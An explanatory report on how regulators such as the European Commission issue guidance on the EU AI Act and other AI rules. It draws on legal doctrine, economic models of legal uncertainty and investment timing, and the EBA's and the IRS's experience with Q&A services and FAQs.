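# How regulators clarify new AI rules, and how the timing affects compliance and innovation

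## What regulatory guidance is and how its pace is measured

Regulatory guidance is material a regulator publishes to explain how it interprets a law or will apply it. It includes guidelines, answers to frequently asked questions (FAQs), letters, bulletins and manuals, and it creates no new legal duty by itself. Legislators write in general terms because they cannot foresee every case, and sometimes because they could not agree on the specifics. Firms therefore often have to wait for guidance to learn what a law means for their products. The wait is a particular problem with artificial intelligence (AI), because a product may have changed by the time the guidance arrives.

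The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Apart from its outright bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk AI systems", meaning systems in certain listed uses or regulated products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, issues guidelines on the Act. Its AI Office prepares them and also supervises general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks. In the United States, agencies have mostly explained how older laws on medical devices, lending or employment apply to AI.

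Firms that have to make decisions before guidance is published must guess what the law means. Publishing earlier helps them, but a regulator that hasn't yet seen many cases has to guess what firms will build.

### Is a CV-sorting tool high-risk?

Software for sorting CVs appears to be high-risk under the AI Act, because Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, covers recruitment systems, in particular those that "analyse and filter job applications". But under Article 6(3), a provider (roughly, the firm that develops a system and sells it under its own name) may take a listed system out of the category if the system only performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. Sorting could be either of those. The exemption excludes any system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them. CVs consist almost entirely of personal data, so the sorting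 software may not qualify.

The European Commission's *AI Act* web page lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of high-risk AI, without qualification. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, are more favourable to vendors. They exempt software that recognises the information in CVs and files it in a database for recruiters to search, as well as software that converts file formats or sorts degrees into standard categories. Software that scores or ranks candidates is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision, because it is enough for the output to appreciably influence that decision. If an exempt filing module feeds a ranking module, the Commission treats the two as one high-risk system.

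This helps a lot, but the draft also lists as high-risk a tool that searches job boards and a recruitment agency's own CV databases for criteria the recruiter types in, such as years of experience, and returns a shortlist. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for programmers with five years' experience also gets a list, so it is hard to tell from the two examples where an exempt database becomes a high-risk tool. The Commission also appears to have made a drafting slip in the database example, where it calls the filing a narrow procedural task but cites the point of Article 6(3) that deals with preparatory tasks.

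According to the European Commission, the provider must first assess its own system, record which condition for exemption applies and why, explain why the system does not profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database. If in doubt, it can ask the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on the market, or the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help desk for the Act. The authority can later disagree with the provider's assessment and order it to bring the system into compliance. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say, but it rules only when a case reaches it, perhaps years after the provider had to decide.

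### The instruments

The table lists the main ways a regulator can clarify a rule. The speeds are rough orders of magnitude. Reliance protection is how far a firm that followed the guidance is safe from penalties if the guidance's interpretation later proves wrong or changes.

| Instrument | Issuer | Usual speed | Reliance protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAQ | Regulator's staff | Days to months | Practically none; often comes with a disclaimer |
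| No-action letter | An agency or its staff, usually at a firm's request | Weeks to months | Some, for the firm that asked and on the facts it described; does not bind courts |
| Guideline | Regulator, often after consultation | Months to years | Weak in law, stronger in practice |
| Code of practice | For general-purpose AI: independent experts with industry and others; the Commission then assesses it | About a year | A provider can use it to show compliance, but gets no legal presumption |
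| Enforcement decision | Regulator or court | Years after the conduct | Binds the parties; other firms can only infer from it |

A no-action letter is a statement by a regulator or its staff that it does not intend to act against the conduct described, or will not recommend action. It is the only fast instrument in the table that offers some real protection, but the protection is narrow. An FAQ is written for a general audience and offers no such protection. In its *Legal notice* for the website that carries its AI Act FAQ, the European Commission describes the content as general information, "not necessarily comprehensive, complete, accurate or up to date", and accepts no liability for it.

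The code of practice is harder to classify. Providers of general-purpose AI models can voluntarily follow it to show that they meet their duties, and the Commission presents it as comparable to a harmonised standard (a European technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal). But only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. This presumption means that the authorities start by assuming that a firm following the standard complies.

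Codes also raise questions of their own. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting one commitment in the code, on who inside a company answers for managing systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist for a single measure. A provider may now read the Act, the code that explains it, and a report that explains part of the code.

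### What force guidance has in law

Under section 553 of the US Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to make a regulation with the force of law must normally publish a proposal, take comments from the public and respond to them, a process known as notice and comment. The section exempts interpretive rules, which state how the agency reads a statute or regulation, and policy statements, which announce how it plans to use its discretion. The exemption is why agencies can issue this guidance quickly, and why there is so much of it. Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) cites estimates that an agency's guidance runs to twenty, forty or even two hundred times as many pages as its regulations.

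Everyone agrees that policy statements must not be binding, but courts disagree about interpretive rules. Parrillo notes that some courts want agencies to keep an open mind about these rules in each case, while more courts let an agency hold to its interpretation as rigidly as to a regulation, on the theory that the duty comes from the underlying law.

An agency can also reverse itself quickly. In 2006 the Department of Labor told the mortgage industry that typical loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, and in 2010 it withdrew that opinion and said they were, without notice and comment either time. Lower courts had held that an agency needed the full procedure to change a settled reading of its own regulation. The Supreme Court rejected this in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), holding that an agency can change an interpretive rule without notice and comment because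 it can issue one that way. The justices added that Congress sometimes protects firms from the effects of such a change. The wage laws, for example, contain a defence for employers who relied in good faith on the agency's written interpretation. A firm is in a much weaker position where Congress has provided no such defence.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, the doctrine under which judges had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The ruling changes less for informal guidance, which had seldom qualified for *Chevron* deference and carried only as much weight as its reasoning deserved. But the Court also wrote that an agency's reading earns particular respect if the agency issued it around the time of the statute and has held to it since. Early and stable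 guidance should therefore count for more in court than late or often-changed guidance, though it is unclear how much more.

Article 96 of the EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026, requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on seven topics, including prohibited practices and the definition of an AI system, and to update them "when deemed necessary". It sets a publication deadline for only one of the seven. Guidelines on high-risk classification have a separate legal basis in Article 6(5). Article 96 does not specify whether the guidelines are binding, but in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems the Commission states that they are not, and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

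In competition law, a firm can partly hold the Commission to its own guidance. The Court held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) that the Commission may not depart from its guidelines without good reason, since doing so could breach equal treatment or legitimate expectations. But in *Expedia* (2012) it held that a Commission notice did not bind national competition authorities. If the same reasoning applies to the AI Act, which is a guess, a developer of general-purpose models that deals with the AI Office is better placed to rely on the guidance than the CV vendor, whose supervisor is usually a national authority. The difference may matter little to the vendor in practice. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard tells its clients that the draft guidelines strongly indicate the Commission's likely approach, and that firms should expect national authorities to follow it.

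### Why firms follow documents that do not bind them

If guidance is not binding, a firm with a better reading of the law could ignore it. Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, wanted to know why so few firms seem to feel free to do so. Critics of US agencies had argued for decades that officials use guidance to impose rules while avoiding notice and comment. Most scholarship on this question relied on court cases, which cover only the tiny share of guidance that is litigated.

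Between September 2016 and July 2017, Parrillo interviewed 135 people across eight fields of regulation, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each. Of these, 26% were career officials in the agencies, 48% worked in industry and 19% worked in NGOs and unions. Of the 100 people outside the agencies, 58 had once been agency officials. He found interviewees by starting with contacts at the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, and asking each person who else knew the subject. Nearly half of the interviewees were experts on either the Environmental Protection Agency or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

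Firms often face overwhelming practical pressure to follow guidance, as critics have argued, and agencies are sometimes inflexible when a firm asks to do things differently. Parrillo attributes the pressure mainly to how Congress designed each regulatory scheme. He attributes the inflexibility to demands for consistency, many of them from industry, and to the resources needed to evaluate exceptions. He found that bad faith, which critics had suspected, was rarely the cause.

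Pre-approval puts the clearest pressure on firms to follow guidance. A drug maker cannot sell a drug until the FDA approves it, and a month of delay can cost more than following the guidance, so there is little point in contesting it even if the firm is right about the law. Continuous monitoring creates pressure more slowly. A firm that is inspected repeatedly will eventually break some rule and need the agency's goodwill when the agency finds out. Following guidance is an easy way to earn that goodwill. People inside the firm, especially compliance staff, also tend to favour following guidance, whatever the lawyers think of its legal status.

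For a firm that needs no approval and seldom meets an inspector, what remains is the risk of a single enforcement case. Parrillo splits that risk into the chance of detection (*d*), the cost of going through the proceeding whatever its outcome (*c*), the chance that the agency or court finds a violation (*v*) and the sanction (*s*). Put together, the expected cost of ignoring the guidance is

*d* × (*c* + *v* × *s*).

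Suppose, with invented numbers, that *d* is 20%, *c* is €500,000, *v* is 30% and *s* is €2 million. The expected cost of not following the guidance is then €220,000. A firm that could follow the guidance for €150,000 will do so, even though it expects to win seven cases out of ten.

The pressure is far from universal. Parrillo found it weak among smaller firms under workplace-safety rules, in the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection work, and among nonbank lenders and similar firms under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. He found his interviewees through referrals from a Washington network, not random sampling, so his results can't be used to estimate percentages. He also did not study AI rules, but his work identifies conditions to look for elsewhere.

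Under the AI Act, those conditions suggest that guidance will influence some companies more than others. The CV vendor doesn't need approval before it sells and may never deal with its national authority, so on Parrillo's account the guidelines should have fairly little influence on it. Its customers may add some pressure, because the European Commission encourages organisations that buy such systems to check in the EU database whether the provider has claimed an exemption. The few companies that build the largest general-purpose models deal with the AI Office repeatedly, so they have more reason to follow its guidance to protect that relationship.

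### Four measures of pace

Lead time is the number of days from the publication of guidance to the application date, the day from which a firm must meet the legal duty. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are dated 20 July 2026, and the duties they explain applied from 2 August, so the lead time was 13 days. Lead time is negative when guidance comes after the application date. For example, the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices appeared two days after the prohibitions began to apply, so their lead time was −2 days.

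The lead time of guidance changes when the statutory deadline moves. When the European Commission published its draft guidance on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, the statutory date for uses such as recruitment was 2 August 2026, 75 days later. The EU then moved that date to 2 December 2027, which increased the draft's lead time to 562 days. The final version will have a shorter lead time. The compliance-software vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised it by the end of 2026, and adoption on 31 December would leave 336 days. Lead times for drafts and final texts therefore need to be counted separately. Lead time also doesn't measure how long the work takes. For example, 13 days may be enough to add a notice to a chatbot but far too few to rebuild a product.

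The revision interval is the time between one version of a guidance document and the next. A corrected footnote and a complete reversal both count as revisions. A long interval may mean that the text is sound or that the regulator has stopped reviewing it. One version of the European Commission's FAQ gave February 2026 for the high-risk guidelines and 2 August 2026 for the start of the duties for Annex III systems. Both dates were wrong within months, and more careful drafting would not have prevented this.

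Response time runs from the day the regulator receives a question to the day it gives a substantive reply. An automatic acknowledgement should not count as a reply. This matters for the AI Act Service Desk because, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, a firm that submits an online form first gets an acknowledgement by email and later the actual response. When the desk was new, the law firm RPC wrote in *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk* that the desk's reliability and turnaround times were still untested.

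The share of questions answered is the number of substantive replies divided by the number of questions received. It should be reported alongside the average time to answer, because that average leaves out questions that never get a reply. For example, suppose two regulators each receive 100 questions, 60 easy and 40 hard. Both answer the easy ones in 5 days, but the first ignores the hard ones while the second takes 50 days to answer each. Their average times are 5 days and 23 days, so the first regulator looks more than four times as fast. The shares answered, 60% and 100%, show that the first regulator left 40 questions unanswered. Neither measure counts questions that firms don't ask for fear of drawing attention.

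The biggest gap in all four measures is that they don't capture the quality of the answer. If the CV vendor asks whether its tool is high-risk and hears within a day that this depends on the intended purpose, the regulator scores well on time and on share, but the vendor has learned nothing new. The draft guidelines took more than 21 months from the Act's entry into force, but they tell the vendor that ranking counts as high-risk and filing does not. A good answer is specific enough to act on, the same whichever official gives it, and still right when an authority or a court later examines the product. The first two qualities can be checked fairly soon, by having experts read a sample of replies or by sending the same case to two offices. The third may take years to check, and by then the vendor has already built its product.

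Regulatory learning is the process by which regulators change a rule's interpretation or text in response to experience with it. The European Commission makes some provision for this in the draft, which says it plans to keep collecting practical cases through the Service Desk and regulatory sandboxes. Sandboxes are supervised schemes in which firms test products while a regulator advises them or relaxes some rules.

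## When to publish: the costs of early, late and changing guidance

For decades, economists have studied the trade-off between settling a question early and waiting to learn more, mostly without AI in mind. Their models help identify when a regulator should hurry, but they can't be used to set a publication date.

### When it pays to settle a question in advance

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when the law gets its content, whereas lawyers often distinguish them by how precise they are. A lawmaker gives a rule its content before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Under a standard, such as a ban on "excessive speed", a court decides afterwards what was excessive. The lawmaker has to work out what a rule should require only once, but under a standard every careful driver has to work it out, and a court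 does so again for each case. Rules therefore take more work to make and less to use, and the extra work is worthwhile when the same situation comes up often.

Guidance works much like a rule. Suppose a regulator spends €200,000 working out whether a type of CV-sorting tool is high-risk, and each vendor then spends €1,000 reading the answer. Without the answer, each vendor would spend €5,000 on lawyers. Guidance lowers the total cost if more than 50 vendors face the question. For 300 vendors, the total would fall from €1.5 million to €500,000. For ten vendors with an unusual product, it would rise from €50,000 to €210,000, so the regulator would do better to let them rely on their own lawyers.

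The threshold is probably higher for AI. Guidance doesn't bind courts, so a cautious vendor will still pay for some legal advice. If it spends 3 after publication instead of 1, the regulator needs 100 vendors to break even. The answer may also go out of date. If 100 vendors a year face the question but product changes make the answer obsolete after four months, only about 33 vendors benefit, which is too few even at the lower threshold.

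Kaplow also treated timing and complexity as separate issues, since a lawmaker can settle a question early without covering every variant of it. For example, the European Commission's draft guidelines settle the status of ranking tools but not of every searchable CV database.

### Too much compliance and too little

A firm that goes ahead without an answer from the regulator has to guess how careful to be. This uncertainty can make firms more cautious or less. The standard reference is Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), which addresses the same problem as their earlier working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985).

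Suppose a vendor can spend 10 more on testing its tool for bias, and that this would cut the chance of a penalty of 50 from 60% to 20%. The testing would save the vendor 0.4 × 50 = 20 in expected penalties, so it spends the money, even if the testing is worth only 5 to the public and half of the spending is wasted. Now suppose the same testing would be worth 15 to the public but would only cut the chance of the penalty from 30% to 25%. The vendor would save only 2.5 in expected penalties by spending 10, so it doesn't do the testing.

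Calfee and Craswell describe the firm's choice by a number *x*, the amount of risk it imposes on other people. The expected harm is *L*(*x*), and *F*(*x*) is the chance that a court will find *x* too high, in which case the firm pays for all the harm. At the level of *x* that is best for society, the firm's incentive to take a little more risk is

[1 − *F*(*x*)] × *L*′(*x*) − *F*′(*x*) × *L*(*x*),

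where *L*′ and *F*′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise with *x*. If this is positive, the firm takes too much risk, and if it is negative, the firm is too careful. The term with 1 − *F* is the extra harm that the firm expects to get away with. The term with *F*′ is the extra chance of having to pay the whole bill.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *F* is 50%, *L* is 50, and one more unit of risk adds 10 to the harm. If that unit also adds 15 percentage points to the chance of liability, the result is 5 − 7.5 = −2.5, and the firm overcomplies. If it adds only 5 points, the result is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the firm undercomplies. The firm is equally likely to be found liable in both cases, but a bit more care lowers that chance more in the first.

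Whether firms overcomply or undercomply also depends on the form of the penalty. If a firm that slightly oversteps pays only for the harm above the permitted level, the *F*′ term drops out and the firm always undercomplies. Overcompliance comes from penalties that are large even for a marginal breach. Compliance with the AI Act will therefore depend heavily on how authorities fine small mistakes, such as an honest misclassification.

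In an appendix, Calfee and Craswell assume that courts are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient, and find that firms still tend to overcomply. They find that undercompliance is most likely when the ideal level of risk is close to zero. If this carries over to AI, vague law would be most likely to produce too little care in uses where almost no risk is acceptable.

Guidance can limit overcompliance even if it only narrows the range of plausible readings, because a firm has no reason to go beyond the strictest reading it thinks possible. But the regulator also has to set the standard at the right level. In the model, a stricter standard usually makes firms more careful, though by less than the standard rises. If a firm is so far short of the standard that a little more care would barely improve its chance of being found compliant, a stricter standard can lead it to take even less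 care.

Firms also have a reason to dislike uncertainty in itself. When the law becomes vaguer, a firm gains little by adjusting its effort slightly, but it loses directly because the regulator is more likely to disapprove of what it does. Baker and Raskolnikov use this in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* to explain why large, well-advised companies lobby agencies for clarity and will accept less favourable rules to get it.

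### Why firms wait for an answer

A firm can postpone the product instead of guessing. The theory of such decisions comes from finance, and the standard textbook is Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). An investment that a firm can postpone but cannot undo is like a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Investing uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value as part of the cost of investing.

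Pindyck, in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), gives the example of a widget factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At 10% interest, building today is worth $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386.

An open legal question works the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a CV tool costs 100 to build and will earn 150 if the authorities read the law leniently or 70 if they read it strictly, with equal odds. Launching now is worth 75 + 35 − 100 = 10. If the answer will arrive in a year, the vendor can wait and build only if the reading is lenient, which is worth 0.5 × 50 / 1.1 = 22.7, discounted at 10% a year. Waiting costs about 2.3, because the profits in the lenient case arrive a year late,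 but it saves the expected loss of 15 from the strict case. With these numbers, the vendor should launch now only if the answer is at least about ten years away.

A ten-year wait is unrealistic for an AI product. The example produces it by assuming that the tool will sell just as well after the delay. If a year's delay would cost the vendor more than about 19% of its earnings, because rivals launch first or the software becomes outdated, it should launch now. Pindyck makes a similar exception for a firm that expects a competitor to enter a market with room for only one firm. The vendor should also launch now if the answer can't change its decision, as when the tool would earn 105 even under the strict reading.

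A regulator can delay investment just by promising guidance. If the vendor expects no answer for decades, it launches, since 10 is better than nothing. If the regulator then says guidance will come within a year, the vendor waits, even though the law hasn't changed. The promise may still be worth making, because in half of all cases it saves the vendor from building a product that would lose money. But in the other half, the public goes without a useful product for a year.

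Missed deadlines make this worse. Suppose the tool's earnings fall by 10% for each year of delay. Launching now is worth 10, waiting one year for the regulator's answer is worth 15.9, and waiting two years is worth 8.9. A vendor that knew it would have to wait two years would therefore launch now. But if the regulator promises an answer in one year and takes two, the vendor waits the first year, then waits again because launching without an answer would lose money, and ends up with 8.9. The EU's high-risk guidelines have already missed one published date.

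The same arithmetic applies to guidance that might change. Suppose the regulator has published the lenient reading, but the vendor sees a 40% chance that it will switch to the strict one within a year. Launching now is worth 18, while waiting to see is worth 27.3. The vendor should rely on the guidance at once only if it puts the chance of a reversal below about 13%, and it is hard to be that confident about an agency whose leadership changes with elections. Pindyck similarly thought that stable and credible economic policy might do more for investment than tax incentives or interest rates.

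A regulator that can't answer yet can still encourage firms to launch by offering reliance protection. In the original example, suppose a vendor that launches now was guaranteed to earn 96 even after a strict ruling, perhaps because it gets extra time to adapt. Launching is then worth 23, slightly more than waiting. The drawback for the public is that a product that turns out to need strict controls stays on the market without them for longer.

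Governments can also stop firms from waiting by committing early to a policy that depends less on later news. *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) works this out for subsidies. In its example, a company can invest 6 and earn 1 in each of two periods, or 1 in total if it waits until the second. Each unit of subsidy costs the government 1 or 2, with equal odds, depending on its finances, and everyone learns which in the second period. The cheapest plan would pay 8 if subsidies turn out cheap and nothing if they turn out expensive, but the company would then wait to find out. To get it to invest at once, the government has to promise 5 in the cheap case and 3 in the expensive one. The average subsidy is 4 under both plans, but the government's expected cost rises from 4 to 5.5, and the company is no better off.

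Choi and colleagues apply their results to environmental subsidies and research incentives, so extending them to guidance is a guess, though it seems a reasonable one. A regulator that wants firms to act before it knows much may have to commit to keeping its interpretation largely unchanged, even if it later learns that another would have been better.

Firms can also run a small trial while they wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies adopt AI. In the model, a company that runs a pilot learns about its own organisation and can still choose to deploy later, while a company that only waits doesn't learn this. However, a pilot helps more with commercial doubts than with legal ones, because a firm can't find out how a regulator will interpret the law by testing software on its own staff.

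The size of these effects is much less certain. Simulations in McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* showed that it was sometimes best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost, under assumptions they considered reasonable. But Pindyck wrote in 1990 that it was "not at all clear how large these effects should be". Gans (2024), a paper on AI adoption, presents a study by Galasso and Luo as evidence that legal uncertainty discourages innovation. The study found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. That fall may partly reflect the prospect of higher liability rather than uncertainty about the law. Research on FDA guidance for medical devices measures the effects of uncertainty more directly.

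### How long a regulator should wait

Lawmakers also have the option to wait. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) treats a new law as an investment whose costs the legislature can't recover if the law turns out badly. According to Fagan and Khan, who also model the timing of rules, delay makes sense in this framework when the lawmaking costs are sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of the rule is growing and its short-term benefits are small.

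Will Rinehart, in *The Value of Waiting* (2025), uses this kind of reasoning against passing AI bills early. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, he argues that with new technologies it is often best to wait and see where problems arise. The argument is much weaker for withholding guidance on a law that already exists. Firms have no new duty until a bill passes, but once it is law they have to comply even if the regulator hasn't explained it, so they have to guess what it requires.

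A small model makes the regulator's choice more concrete. Let *c* be the cost of each month of silence, *K* the cost of correcting an error after publication, and *p* the chance that guidance published today would contain one. While the regulator waits it learns, and the chance of error shrinks at a rate *λ* per month. If it publishes after *t* months, the expected total cost is

*c·t* + *K·p·e*^(−*λt*).

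The regulator should wait as long as another month of learning saves more than another month of silence costs. The two are equal when *λpK·e*^(−*λt*) = *c*, so the best time to publish is

*t*\* = ln(*λpK*/*c*)/*λ*,

or immediately if *λpK* is no larger than *c*. Tannira and Bettencourt, in *Why wait?* (2026), derive a rule of the same form for choices as different as retirement and resource extraction: wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and act when the two are equal.

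For example, if *c* = 1, *p* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.1, the best wait is about seven months when correcting an error costs 40. If it costs 20, the regulator should publish at once.

| Months until publication | Cost of silence | Expected cost of error (*K* = 40) | Total (*K* = 40) | Total (*K* = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 14.8 | 17.8 | 10.4 |
| 7 | 7 | 9.9 | 16.9 | 12.0 |
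| 12 | 12 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 15.0 |
| 16 | 16 | 4.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| 24 | 24 | 1.8 | 25.8 | 24.9 |

With *K* at 40, waiting for the ideal time saves only about 3 out of 20 compared with publishing today, and that gain disappears by 16 months. Publishing a few months before or after the ideal time makes little difference, but waiting two years is much worse than publishing a flawed text today.

A long wait makes sense only when the learning rate, *λ*, is intermediate. If *λ* falls to 0.05, the regulator should publish immediately, because it learns too little each month to justify waiting. If *λ* rises to 0.5, it should wait less than five months, because by then it has learned most of what it needs. Not knowing enough is therefore a poor reason to delay unless the regulator is learning more in the meantime.

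How fast a regulator learns depends partly on its staff and on whether anyone reports problems to it. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should start building the capacity to govern AI early, because it takes a long time to build and a government that waits for uncertainty to resolve may run out of time to prepare. A regulator that postpones both its guidance and its hiring leaves companies without answers and learns little from the delay.

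The cost of silence should rise as the application date approaches and firms have to commit themselves, and fall when legislators postpone that date, as the EU did for recruitment tools. If the postponement halves *c* to 0.5 in the example with *K* = 40, the best wait doubles to about 14 months. So the regulator may publish later and use up part of the extra time that a postponement gives firms.

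The case for publishing early is stronger when errors cost less to correct, and a regulator has some influence over that cost, *K*. Changing a web page costs almost nothing, and most of *K* is what firms have spent building to the wrong interpretation, so it grows the longer an error stands. A clearly labelled draft keeps *K* low because few firms will rebuild a product around it, and an early review date catches mistakes before many firms have built on them. But a regulator can't keep revising guidance without limit, because firms that expect constant revisions go back to waiting. *K* should then also include the damage to the next version's credibility.

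The model also assumes that the regulator learns while it is silent, but it can learn some things only once guidance is in use. Suppose *λ* would be 0.1 if firms were selling products under published guidance but is only 0.02 before that. Then *λpK* is 0.4, less than the monthly cost of silence, and the regulator should publish at once. A later version of *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* includes a similar extension, in which acting immediately also produces some information.

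This can produce a standoff in which vendors hold back products until they know how the regulator reads the law, and the regulator holds back guidance until it has seen more products. Each side may be acting sensibly, but neither learns much. Vendors that launch anyway end the standoff, but they may well be the ones least worried about the law, so their products could give the regulator a skewed picture.

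Learning from use is dangerous if the harm is hard to reverse. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that its developer can't scale back, and allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. It proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how fast the technology can grow and adjusting the cap as information arrives. The cap works even if the developer knows more than the regulator or ignores some of the harm. Similarly, in Acemoglu and Lensman's model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, gradual adoption is best for society when society can learn about the risks over time.

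Neither model is about guidance, but a regulator could borrow the idea by answering first for small deployments and extending the answer as cases come in. This approach would still miss some problems because, as Koh and Sanguanmoo note, a side effect may become visible only with time. There is also a case for deliberately leaving some questions open so that firms try different solutions.

### Unequal firms, cautious officials and lobbying

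Calfee and Craswell assume that all firms have the same costs and benefits, and the timing model uses a single *c* for all firms. But a legal opinion costs small and large firms about the same. Suppose a reliable opinion costs 5 and no guidance is coming. For the vendor whose tool costs 100, knowing the answer today is worth 15, because it raises expected profit from 10 to 25. For a vendor with a product one-tenth the size, it is worth 1.5. So only the large vendor buys the opinion, and the small one has to guess. Reading each revision of the guidance also takes roughly the same effort whatever the firm's size.

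The same uncertainty may also lead small firms to take too few precautions. In the earlier example, spending 10 to reduce the chance of a penalty of 50 by 40 percentage points was worth it. A start-up with only 10 to lose can't pay a penalty of 50, so the same precaution saves it just 4 in expected penalties and it takes the risk. A risk-averse owner with a lot to lose will lean towards caution, since Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion strengthens the incentive to overcomply. A regulator's silence can therefore make established companies too cautious and start-ups not cautious enough, and an average across firms would hide both effects.

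Officials' own incentives can lead them to wait too long. A regulator that publishes a mistake can expect complaints from everyone who followed it, while the costs of silence are spread across firms that may never launch anything. If an official counts errors at twice their true cost and silence at half its true cost, the official's preferred wait in the example with *K* = 40 rises from 7 months to almost 21. The true expected cost is then 23.3, which is higher than if the regulator had published immediately. Politics can also lead to earlier publication, for instance if ministers want to announce new investment before an election.

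Lobbying could shorten the ideal wait. If each month of delay gives companies more time to push for a convenient reading, waiting adds errors as well as removing them. Suppose this pressure raises the chance of a bad interpretation by one percentage point a month. With *K* = 40, that has the same effect as raising the monthly cost of silence from 1 to 1.4, and the best wait falls from seven months to about three and a half. At 2.5 points a month, the regulator should publish at once. These rates are guesses, and a longer wait might even reduce this risk, because the best-funded lobbyists are often ready on the first day and a longer consultation gives small firms and NGOs time to respond.

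## Answering firms' questions: FAQs, help desks and no-action letters

A regulator can also clarify a law by answering firms' questions. If it publishes the answer, as in an FAQ, small firms can read it as easily as large ones. A reply to a single firm can deal with that firm's actual product, but the firm has to describe the product first. Most of the evidence on these services is descriptive, such as agencies' counts of questions and letters. Hardly anyone has measured whether the answers changed what firms did.

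### Where questions get stuck

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that tries to make bank supervision consistent across member states, has answered questions about EU banking law since 2013. Information it has published about the service shows where questions are delayed.

The first obstacle for firms is getting a question accepted. According to the EBA's *Single Rulebook Q&A*, anyone may ask, but the agency accepts questions about a technical standard only after the standard has appeared in the Official Journal. It makes an exception for some draft reporting standards, so that banks can prepare their systems. A bank that wants to start work on any other standard before the text is final has to guess what it will require.

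EBA staff then sort the questions and publish each one as rejected or under review. The EBA withholds questioners' personal data from the European Commission and national authorities (EBA, 2024). This probably makes banks more willing to ask, since some of those authorities supervise them.

The EBA answers questions about how to apply a provision in practice and sends the Commission any questions about what the law means. National authorities take part throughout the legal review.

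The service had received over 4,440 questions by the end of 2018, according to the EBA's *Feedback on the review of the use, usefulness and implementation* (2019). The EBA had answered about 1,545 of them (35%) and rejected about 1,360 (31%). Most of the remaining 1,500 or so were presumably still waiting. Over five and a half years, the service received an average of about 67 questions a month, and the EBA answered 23 and rejected 21. At 23 answers a month, it would have needed more than five years to answer the rest, even with no new questions.

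The EBA (2022) dealt with the backlog by rejecting the unanswered questions from before 2020, unless an answer was nearly finished. It reasoned that new legislation had probably made most of them irrelevant, and invited people to resubmit any that still mattered. This was a sensible way to clear the queue, but everyone affected had waited more than two years for a rejection, and the banks had to guess how to comply in the meantime.

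The EBA also set a target of answering future questions within nine months and began to favour those that matter to many firms, which puts firms with unusual products at a disadvantage. By February 2022 it had answered just over 2,100 questions since the launch, so its pace after 2018 had fallen to roughly 15 a month.

Correcting published answers gets the least attention. The EBA does not systematically review its answers when the law changes, and instead tells users to check the date of each one against the current text. This saves the agency work, but every bank that finds an old answer has to repeat the check.

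In 2018, the EBA surveyed banks and national authorities about whether banks follow its answers, and 47 of 54 banks and 30 of 32 authorities replied. They reported 29 answers that someone had not applied, out of about 620 on the main banking laws. Some respondents thought the answer contradicted the legislation, while others found it unclear or needed time to change their systems. The true number is probably higher, because a bank has little reason to tell a regulator that it ignored an answer. The EBA had planned to examine how banks and authorities applied a sample of answers, but dropped this for lack of resources.

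The questions also revealed possible errors and inconsistencies in the banking laws. The Commission asked the EBA for a list of them, and the EBA supplied one in 2016. A question can therefore be useful to the regulator even if the answer comes too late for the firm that asked it.

### FAQs that changed without notice

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), uses FAQs because it can publish them faster than formal rulings. For years it also replaced answers without warning and without keeping the old versions. According to the tax blog Procedurally Taxing (2021), the law professors Alice Abreu and Richard Greenstein argued that this may have violated taxpayers' right to challenge the IRS's position. A taxpayer who had followed the earlier answer might have had no way to prove what it was.

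In October 2021 the IRS (2021) began publishing important FAQs on new tax laws as dated fact sheets, announcing each change and keeping earlier versions online. It also promised that taxpayers who rely on an FAQ reasonably and in good faith will not owe a negligence penalty or other accuracy-related penalty if the answer is wrong. The promise also covers FAQs from before 2021.

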